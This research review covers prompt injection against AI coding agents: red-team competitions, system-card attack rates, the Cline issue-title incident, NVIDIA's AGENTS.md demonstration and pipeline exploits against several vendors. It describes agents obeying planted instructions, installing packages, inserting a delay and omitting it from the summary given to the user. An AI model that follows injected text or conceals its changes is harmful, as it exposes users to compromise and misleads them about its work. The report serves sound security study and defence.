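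Resistance to TAB's distractors also doesn't reliably indicate how often a model would carry out a harmful request, because the distractors are harmless and safety training gives the model no reason to refuse them. In SWE-Touch, the user appears to approve the conflicting edit, which is not normally the case when an outsider makes a change. The runs with a silent edit resemble tampering more closely, but they covered only four models.

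Models generated the alterations in these experiments without regard to whether the tested agent would fall for them. An attacker can try many versions and keep the one that works, as TrojanBench and SWEADV did. The failure rates in these experiments therefore probably underestimate how often agents would fail against such an attacker.

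## Red-team competitions and developers' own tests

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and can rewrite a planted text until it works. Some testers are people competing for prize money, and others are programs that developers run against their own models before release. The strongest models of 2026 withstood more than 99% of single attempts in these tests, far more than in most of the experiments so far. This is partly because the models are newer. The tests also seem to mainly use instructions to do something no user would want, which models have learned to recognise, rather than disguised edits such as a changed package source.

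### Attackers that learn from failure

Researchers write a fixed test set once and run it on every agent. The set is easy to reuse and gives each model the same attacks, but it soon becomes outdated. Developers can train on published attacks, and a model that recognises their wording may still obey a new attack. An adaptive attacker instead reads the agent's response, changes the attack text and tries again.

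Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, shows how much test results depend on the attacker. In late 2025, Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 as an agent operating a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The attacks came from Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that uses search, reinforcement learning and human advice to improve its attacks. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, Opus 4.5 withstood every attack. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade, which beat the same model in the same mode in 78.6% of scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

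### Why rates come with a number of attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so a prompt injection that fails once may work the next time, and an attacker can also try a different one. Developers therefore report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that this rate for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

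If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the rate after *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The 99% is well above the reported 63%, probably because targets differ in difficulty. An attacker breaks the easy ones early, so further attempts on those add nothing, but may not break the hard ones even after 100 attempts. The last column of this table uses an invented mix in which 37% of targets can never be broken and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time.

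| Attempts | Every target equally hard | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The mix matches the reported rates almost exactly, but so would many others, so the match doesn't show that 37% of the targets are safe. A more realistic mix would include targets that fall only after several hundred attempts. Any spread in difficulty makes the rate after many attempts lower than the formula gives, because the formula's curve flattens as *p* rises. Learning raises the rate, because an adaptive attacker's later attempts build on the earlier ones.

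The right number of attempts to measure depends on the attack. An attacker who can keep trying against one company will eventually succeed at about the rate measured for many attempts. An attacker who plants one text in a popular public project gets one attempt at each agent that reads it. If that text works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, an average of 20 will obey it, whether or not the attempts are independent.

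### Which test the 63% belongs to

The three rates for Opus 4.5 come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card presents as a benchmark "for tool use", so they are not coding results. The same card reports a separate coding test with extended thinking on, in which the Shade attacker succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of scenarios after 200 attempts. Using 63% as the coding rate would overstate that rate more than sixfold, even though the coding test allowed twice as many attempts.

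The 63% probably isn't a rate for planted instructions alone either. Anthropic published two ART charts for Opus 4.5. One covered only indirect prompt injection, and the other added attacks by a malicious user, including jailbreaks. In February 2026, after correcting errors in the benchmark's grading, Anthropic reported a 16.5% rate for indirect injection against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. The corrections could explain some of the gap between 16.5% and 63%, but the 63% more likely comes from the combined chart.

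### A competition with a concealment rule

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) gives the results of a public competition. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding and 8 involved computer use. The published rates leave out four scenarios from an opening round.

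Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was already at work, with a gap for the planted text. In the coding scenarios, the gap might be in a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. Many of these conversations came from real coding sessions, and some of the projects were copies of open-source ones. Participants knew exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take. The action, such as inserting a backdoor during a bug fix, resembled the work in progress but was always something the user clearly wouldn't want. Participants could watch the agent's response, revise the text and try again, but they didn't know which model they were attacking.

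An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of the attack. A program checked for the action, and a language model scored the message. An agent that took the action and then told the user about it therefore counted as having resisted, whereas most of the issue and README experiments would have counted this as a successful attack. In seven scenarios, only the program's check applied, so concealment wasn't required.

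The rule greatly lowers the headline rates. Attacks on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 0.5% of the time, but only 23.7% of the attacks that made it carry out the action also met the conditions on its message. This implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded in 8.5%. The higher figures are more relevant to someone mainly worried about the damage, since the lower ones count only cases where the user would also have been left unaware.

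| Setting | Attempts that succeeded (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% (4.68 to 4.96) |
| Computer use | 3.13% (2.96 to 3.31) |
| Coding | 2.51% (2.41 to 2.62) |

Coding had the lowest rate. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is because the coding conversations were genuine and so looked more like the models' safety training data. Participants also chose which scenarios to attack and how long to persist, which may explain part of the gap. The narrow intervals don't account for these choices, and they treat the attempts as independent, although a few skilled people made a disproportionate share of the successful ones and often reused the same text.

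Successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in all 37. A family of nearly identical attack texts from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

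The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats a resistant model is therefore a threat to nearly every model, but a model's success against attacks written for weaker models is little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who had practised on it.

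### Claude in the coding tests

Anthropic has reported coding results with Shade since Opus 4.5. VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.6 system card separates results by type of work, number of attempts and whether added safeguards were on, so coding can be tracked separately. All figures below come from tests with extended thinking. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of 200 attack attempts succeeded.

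| Card | Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
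| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

The July figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which used 40 scenarios. The February test probably used 40 as well, since its percentages all match whole numbers of scenarios out of 40. When an attacker breaks none of 40 scenarios, the long-run rate could still be as high as about 9%, even against that same attacker.

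The table's February and July results don't form a single series. In February, Shade's attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios against Opus 4.6. In July, they succeeded in 23 of 40 against the later Opus 4.8, and in 38 of 40 when it ran without extended thinking. Either the model had become less resistant or the attacker had become stronger. The computer-use results make a stronger attacker plausible, but the July table leaves out Opus 4.6, and including it would have settled the question. The February result doesn't prove that Anthropic had solved the problem for coding agents.

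In the July test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. This gap may overstate Opus 5's improvement. Anthropic says the attacker practised on "a previous set of models" and then used what it had learned on the newest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, Shade had practised on it but not on Opus 5. That practice could matter a lot, since in the competition, attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time.

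Attacks again succeeded unevenly across scenarios. The 0.56% attack success rate against Opus 5 amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. If those successes had been spread at random across the 40 scenarios, they would have broken about 27, but they were concentrated in 13. Knowing the few kinds of situation in which attacks repeatedly work may be more useful to a developer than knowing that the average is low.

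### Recycled attacks and rival models

Anthropic has stopped reporting ART because its models were already scoring close to the best possible. It now uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which comes from another competition round with 28 new scenarios. Gray Swan and its partners selected 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The scenarios mix coding, computer use and tool use, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for coding.

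| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

After one attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is reporting on its competitors here, but its own models were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they ran without added safeguards while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with whatever protection that includes. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly when they wrote the texts.

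People adapted these attacks to other models, but nobody revises them for the model under test, so for Opus 5, IPI is closer to a fixed test set than to an adaptive attack. Within one system card, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with the IPI attacks and 7.03% of the time with Shade in coding. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the mixed benchmark, but slightly fewer attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in coding.

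### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that failed. For indirect prompt injection, this share rose from 96.23%, presumably for Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions.

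The indirect figure is an average over queries. OpenAI doesn't convert it to a rate for many attempts or separate coding from other work, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's coding results. Astra's 0.21% also isn't directly comparable to Opus 5's 0.2% on the IPI benchmark, because the attacks were different.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks without learning to resist injection in general. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed this problem by taking half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't mention such an attacker in its account of the injection test. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra, which is a better check because an outside attacker is less likely to use the same kinds of attack as GPT-Red.

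The kind of attack also mattered for the previous generation. By early August 2026, OpenAI had added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Coding agents mostly face attacks through tools and outside content.

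### Resistance in the model

When a model resists an attack with added safeguards switched off, the resistance must come from the model itself. This kind of resistance has improved across the tests. Shade succeeded far less often against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 on the same test in the same card, and OpenAI's figures improved from one generation to the next.

Developers' own tests provide less evidence about what made the models more resistant. OpenAI says it used adversarial training, in which GPT-Red attacks the model and the model learns to resist while still finishing legitimate tasks. Guo and colleagues used a similar method in an experiment with GPT-5-Mini, and their results support the claim that such training works. Anthropic's results show that Opus 5 is more resistant, but they don't show which part of its training was responsible. No developer has published a frontier model's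 results with and without its injection training, which would be direct evidence of the training's effect.

General ability alone doesn't seem to make models resistant to prompt injection. Across the competition's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success and scores on a hard science exam, and it could have been chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly equal exam scores, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more. Training a model specifically to resist injection doesn't guarantee that it will, however. Meta trained SecAlign-70B for this purpose, but it belonged to the open-weight group that generally did worse than the Claude and GPT models.

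More reasoning has had inconsistent effects. Extended thinking cut the success rate of coding attacks against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%. On the ART benchmark, it raised the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.6 after 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic couldn't explain the increase because Gray Swan doesn't share the benchmark's scenarios or the models' responses. Most models in the competition ran with thinking switched off, so the competition's attack success rates may not apply to coding agents that normally reason first.

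### Safeguards switched on and off

Anthropic's added safeguard for coding uses probes that check the text a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The probes cut the success rate of prompt-injection attacks on coding tasks by about two-thirds for Opus 5, from 0.56% to 0.18%, and by 70% for Opus 4.8. In February, an earlier set of safeguards had cut Sonnet 4.5's rate by 91%, from 18.3% to 1.6%.

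Even with safeguards on, an attacker given 200 attempts broke a quarter of the scenarios with Sonnet 4.5 and 15 of 40 with Opus 4.8. The safeguards barely helped Mythos 5. The success rate for single attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, which could easily be chance. A safeguard that helps a weak model a great deal can add little to a strong one if the few attacks that succeed against the model also get past the probes.

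In auto mode, some of Anthropic's products add a second layer of protection, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The best-known result in the Opus 5 card is that attackers succeeded in none of 129 web browsing scenarios, but this applies only with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies on that result. Without safeguards, attackers given ten attempts at each scenario broke 11 of the 129 when the model used extended thinking and 15 when it didn't. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a long-run success rate of nearly 3%. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that injection attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

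The July coding results cover probes but not auto mode, so they don't show how well the two layers work together for a coding agent. They also omit how often probes flag harmless text. In February, Anthropic said its new browser safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms as the old ones in real use, but it didn't give either rate. False alarms matter more in coding than in browsing because setup guides contain many legitimate instructions that resemble planted ones.

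### What the developers leave out

Developers choose which tests to report on their own models, and they often change them. Anthropic dropped ART and OpenAI dropped two older injection tests, in each case because recent models had nearly perfect scores. That is a sensible reason to stop using a test, but without newer results, outsiders can't tell whether a new model is less resistant to those attacks than earlier models were.

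The 40 coding scenarios are also undisclosed. Secrecy keeps them out of training data, but readers don't know what the agent was doing, where the planted text was or what harm it was meant to cause. Anthropic states that its browser scenarios never appeared in training but makes no such statement about the coding ones. The coding tables don't show how many of the users' tasks the agent completed or how often it warned the user.

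Attack success varies so much by type of work that results for one type can't be assumed to hold for another. In February, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, with extended thinking and no safeguards, broke none of the coding scenarios and 78.6% of the computer-use scenarios. Even within coding, the result depends on what kind of content carries the injected instructions. Jia and colleagues' disguised skill files succeeded 29.2% of the time with the same model. Bagmar and Saraf found that Opus 4.8 never declined to install a package version with a known security hole. An injection test wouldn't catch this failure, because a vulnerable version number contains no instruction.

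### Why these tests are still worth having

The developers' tests of planted commands use stronger attackers than most academic studies do. The competition had hundreds of people working for money, and Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. Both also had help that real attackers rarely get. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and Shade had practised at length on the scenarios in the test. A low attack success rate under these conditions is better evidence of resistance than a low rate on a published list of attacks.

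The tests are also up to date. Anthropic published its results for Opus 5 on the day it released the model, while many of the studies of issues and skill files cover models that their developers had already replaced. The competition's rates also apply only to models from 2025, but Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models.

The system cards also include unfavorable results. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 browser scenarios against Mythos 5 when its safeguards were off, and that Opus 5 was slightly less resistant than Sonnet 5 in coding. Outsiders can check some of the work, because Gray Swan gave the complete competition data to the British and American institutes and published the test software, along with 95 attacks that had worked only on open-weight models.

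The results for Opus 5 don't include attacks by people who had practised on that model. Earlier cards included results from a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly for rewards. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting up that model's bounty and promised to add the results later.

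## Demonstrations against released products and recorded incidents

Security researchers also attack the coding agents that companies ship or use. In a demonstration, they attack a test project or a vendor's own system and report the flaw without harming anyone else. An incident is an attack made without permission that affects other people. The altered release of Cline in February 2026 was an incident, and the other cases here are demonstrations.

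### Incident: the altered Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use as an editor extension or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job on GitHub in which Claude Code read and sorted every new issue. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title directly into Claude Code's prompt.

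The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed within days that someone could therefore use an issue title to instruct the agent. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes testing this on a copy of the project. He wrote a title that presented installing a package as a step to complete before sorting the issue, and the agent installed it in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, but the step in Khan's title was routine setup, which the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments also often accepted from untrusted sources.

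The sorting job could not change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. That publishing job held the publishing credentials. The sorting job's prompt included titles written by strangers, which gave outsiders a way to control it. An outsider who did so could leave altered files in the cache for the publishing job to run.

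Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an investigation of the attack based on public records, also cover what followed in detail.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately. Three later attempts to reach Cline bring no real answer. |
| January 28 | An unknown GitHub user opens an issue with instructions in its title. |
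| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials. |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. He passes this on. |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old credential. |
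| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses an old credential to publish an altered version of Cline. |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version. |

Nobody has fully proved that the attacker got in through the issue title. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do with a title, and Khan calls it the "most obvious path". The strongest evidence comes from Bargury, who recovered the deleted January 28 issue from a public archive and found that its title closely followed Khan's tests, which had been public on GitHub. The user had closed the issue after five minutes and renamed it "user error". Bargury couldn't recover the files that the planted package would have fetched, so the link between this issue and the stolen credential rests on the timing and the matching method.

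The altered release, version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, differed from the previous version only in an added step that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The release was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, a secondary source. Downloads can include repeat and automated installations, so fewer people may have received it. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extension, which has a far larger audience (Khan cites a milestone of five million installs).

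The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Endor Labs, another security company, gave The Hacker News (2026) a similar assessment, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the altered package did not start its background service. Bargury thinks the severity could hardly be higher. The low rating fits what users received but not the access the intruder gained. The damage stayed small mainly because the intruder chose a harmless package, and the same credential could have published a program that stole keys. If the anonymous sender's claim was true, someone also held a credential for the editor extension before Cline replaced it on February 9.

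Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter, partly because the same account had just attacked a New Relic repository set up for bug hunting. The Cline case is still an incident because thousands of downloads delivered software the users had not chosen.

Cline removed the sorting agent and stopped its release jobs from using the cache. It also replaced long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a particular build. The prompt injection could not have led to the February 17 release if Cline had revoked the right credential eight days earlier. Staff had deleted the wrong one, then checked a management page that didn't list the one still active. Cline now tests whether old credentials have stopped working.

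### Demonstration: a dependency that wrote the agent's rules

In the Cline case, the agent read a stranger's text as part of its task. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the text arrived as a rules file. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious software library and added it to a small program that prints a greeting. The library wrote a new AGENTS.md file when the build ran it inside Codex's cloud environment, and behaved normally elsewhere.

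The developer asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex followed the new rules in AGENTS.md and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. The rules also required it to leave the delay out of its summary and add a comment asking other AI tools to do the same. Codex trusted AGENTS.md because of its name and location, although no one on the project had written it.

According to NVIDIA's summary, OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. Two weak secondary sources, Daily AI Bites (2026) and Blockchain News, date NVIDIA's report to July 1, 2025, and OpenAI's closing of the case to August 19. Daily AI Bites also quotes OpenAI's reply in similar words.

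OpenAI is right that the rules file gave the attacker no new access, and NVIDIA concedes this. The library was already running code in the build environment, so it could have edited the source files directly or delayed the program whenever the program called it.

The reply is less convincing about what happens to the change afterwards. If a library edits a source file itself, the developer may find a change that nobody can explain. In NVIDIA's test, the developer's own agent made the change and presented it as the work requested. The delay would also stay in the program after the developer removed the bad library. A developer would have seen the delay by reading the few changed lines, but not by relying on the agent's summary, and many people use agents so that they can read less code.

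The attack in NVIDIA's test may not work on current agents, because its rules openly required secrecy and claimed authority over the user. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 experiments with skill files, openly harmful commands always failed, while disguised ones often worked. NVIDIA also reports only one scenario and no success rate, so the test doesn't show how reliably even the 2025 version of Codex followed the rules.

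### Demonstration: a setup script with its payload elsewhere

Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays researchers for flaws in AI products, described a simpler attack on June 25, 2026, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The project's package failed on first use, and its error message named a setup command. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that fetched text from a record outside the project and executed it. This gave the researchers control of the machine with the developer's permissions. The developer saw two ordinary lines reporting a successful setup.

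The agent trusted the project's documented repair, and the script ran whatever the outside record contained. An attacker could change that record at any time without touching the project, so reviewing the project would not reveal what the script would later run.

Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or reviewer would catch the attack. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the first claim. The payload was not in the repository, but the repository did contain a script that executed unknown text from outside. A reviewer who opened the script could object to that without seeing the text, and a scanner could look for the same pattern. Claude Code could also have opened the script.

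A developer who followed the instructions by hand would have lost control of the machine in the same way. As in NVIDIA's test, using an agent mainly removed a chance for someone to notice the problem. A careful person might read an unfamiliar script before running it, but agents in Schmotz and colleagues' skill-file experiments often ran bundled scripts without opening them. If the developer had required approval for each command, the approval request would have shown only the harmless-looking setup command.

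The case is also relevant to the conflicting results for error messages. Bagmar and Saraf's agents always caught an error message that suggested a bad package. In Hall and Engelbrecht's case, the message named a command that the project's own instructions had already listed. This fits the idea that agents accept an error message when it agrees with what they have read, but the support is weak because Hall and Engelbrecht report neither the number of runs nor the model version.

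In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could, despite the agents' safeguards, run an attacker's code while checking an untrusted project for security problems.

### Demonstrations in the vendors' own build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software. Agents in these jobs usually work with no person present to approve their commands. Before its breach, Cline had given its agent unusually broad powers. Elad Meged of the security company Novee showed that the problem was not limited to Cline by attacking agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in those companies' own GitHub projects, with the default settings.

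Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged first disclosed the flaws in late July and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. In each case, one part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark even though it had more authority than the first check accounted for.

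| Product | What it trusted | Why the trust was misplaced | Vendor's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | Commands that had passed a text check, then read-only commands, then approved websites | Approved actions could run other programs, read secrets and leak them | Three successive patches |
| Gemini CLI | An agent process started without the secrets | It could still read them from the process that had started it | A redesign of how the agent grants trust |
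| Codex | Files left by an earlier pass over an issue | The first pass could write an AGENTS.md file that a more powerful second pass obeyed | Separate, isolated jobs |

Published notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, explain why Anthropic patched repeatedly. Each patch closed the route Meged had just used, and he then found another assumption behind it. For example, the command check looked for suspicious characters in a command's text but did not account for what the receiving program would do with an ordinary-looking option.

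Many of these are faults in the harness. A model that ignored the attacker's issue would have stopped the attack despite them, but none of the published accounts gives the share of attempts in which the model followed the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's resistance tests don't show that the model's resistance would be enough either, because an attacker who can open issues freely can keep trying. Once an attempt succeeds, the harness determines how much the attacker can reach.

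The Codex case also shows where OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA does not apply. In NVIDIA's test, the library that wrote AGENTS.md was already running code in the agent's environment. In OpenAI's own pipeline, the first pass was only meant to classify an issue, while the second held a GitHub credential, so writing the file gave the attacker authority that the first pass lacked. According to the notes, OpenAI later added AGENTS.md to the files its sandbox protects. OpenAI's reply may still be right about a dependency in a single environment, but it needs to be rechecked wherever one agent leaves files for another.

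The possible damage was large. SecurityBrief quotes Anthropic's analysis that the exposure could reach "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets", and reports that Google described the potential result as "supply chain compromises". The Gemini flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Witts attributes that score to Google, while the talk notes attribute it to Meged. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that all three companies released mitigations. Meged's results remain demonstrations, since no account describes an outsider using these flaws against the vendors or their customers.

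### How vendors answered the reports

Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report, and acted only after he made it public. It later told him the delay was unacceptable. The delay mattered because the intruder seems to have copied the method from Khan's public tests while he was waiting for an answer. If Khan had kept his test copy private, this attack might have been prevented, but anyone who found the flaw independently could still have exploited it.

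One of Meged's findings was a way to read files outside the project. Anthropic at first told him that this fell outside its threat model (the set of attacks a product is meant to stop), but that using it to steal data would be of interest. He then used the file access to steal secrets. Anthropic blocked the route by which the secrets had left the system, and he found another. OpenAI similarly dismissed a report about AGENTS.md in 2025, then made a fix after Meged used the same file differently in 2026. Both companies had judged one step by what it could do alone, but the harm came from combining it with others.

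Vendors don't always tell users about the flaws they fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes earlier reports by a researcher named Guan. Anthropic received one in October 2025, rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. GitHub first called its version of the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier that security tools use to warn about known flaws. Anthropic added to its security documentation, but a team that had pinned its pipeline to an older version got no alert to upgrade. Cline was slower to act, but it published an advisory and a detailed account of its mistakes.

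### What one working attack proves

One successful demonstration proves that an attack path existed in a particular version and configuration, which is enough reason for a vendor to close it. It is little evidence of how often the attack works, because researchers usually revise an attack until it succeeds and then publish that version. Even Khan's perfect success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If he made three, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 44% to 100%. Estimating success rates requires repeated trials, such as those with README files and rules files.

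Vendors have patched the pipeline flaws, so those exact attacks should no longer work on current versions. Anthropic's three rounds of patches are a reason to expect more flaws of the same kind, but nobody can tell from them how many remain.

Vulnerable projects are easier to document than attacks on them. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that the security company Aikido found AI coding tools regularly placing untrusted text in development pipelines. Khan says that Aikido's public research described exactly the mistake Cline had made. The research shows that other projects have the same weakness, but not how many attackers have exploited it.

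There appears to be no public count of successful attacks on coding agents in ordinary use. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* comes nearest with 43 attacks, but it counts planted texts rather than agents that obeyed them. Successful attacks can also leave little evidence. In the Cline case, the issue, the account and the attack files disappeared, and Bargury recovered the issue's title only because an outside archive had copied it. Private projects have no public archive. The small number of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, though one well-documented case can't show that they are common.

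## Trials of defences

A team that uses coding agents can defend them in two ways without retraining the model. It can add text to the agent's context, such as a warning in the system prompt or a rules file. It can also put a check outside the model, such as a program that inspects each command before the harness runs it. (Model developers can train in resistance as well, but their customers can't.)

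Defensive text added to the prompt changes what the model looks for as it reads. It is easy to add, needs no new software and lets the model use everything it knows. It fails when the text doesn't cover the danger, when the model overlooks it, or when an attacker's text is more persuasive. An outside check can block a command that the model has already chosen, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It fails when an attack uses a route that the check doesn't monitor, or when a harmful action looks the same to it as a normal one.

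### Prompts that grow more specific

In a follow-up to their main experiments, Bagmar and Saraf added increasingly specific security instructions before the setup request. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex on two projects, one with an untrusted registry hidden in its package list and one with a vulnerable version of a single package. They ran each model five times with each prompt on each project, and the table shows the pooled results for the three models.

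| Security text before the request | Hidden source caught | Vulnerable version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 of 15 |
| Be careful about security | 5 of 15 (33%) | 0 of 15 |
| Verify package names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 13 of 15 (87%) | 0 of 15 |
| Flag any package source other than PyPI | 14 of 15 (93%) | 0 of 15 |

Mentioning sources at all produced the largest gain. Specifying which sources to flag improved the result by one run, which could be chance. The third prompt also asked the agents to warn about anything suspicious, but they still installed the vulnerable version every time, even when one of them remarked that it was "quite old".

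Bagmar and Saraf then told Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known vulnerabilities and not to install a vulnerable one without a warning. The model refused the package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without the instruction. Each time, it named the vulnerability and asked how to proceed.

The models could already describe such vulnerabilities, but the setup request didn't prompt them to use that knowledge. When told to check sources, they look at where each package comes from, and a vulnerable release from PyPI passes that check. A warning therefore helps mainly with the dangers it covers.

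The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because the version prompt was tested only on Sonnet 4.6 and the other prompts only on the Codex models. GPT-5.5, which rarely relayed npm's advisories in another test, might respond less well.

The rise from 0% may also overstate the benefit, because in the main experiments the same three models caught the hidden source in 9 of 30 runs with no security text. That is significantly more than 0 of 15 (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's test). A rise from 30% to about 90% would still be large.

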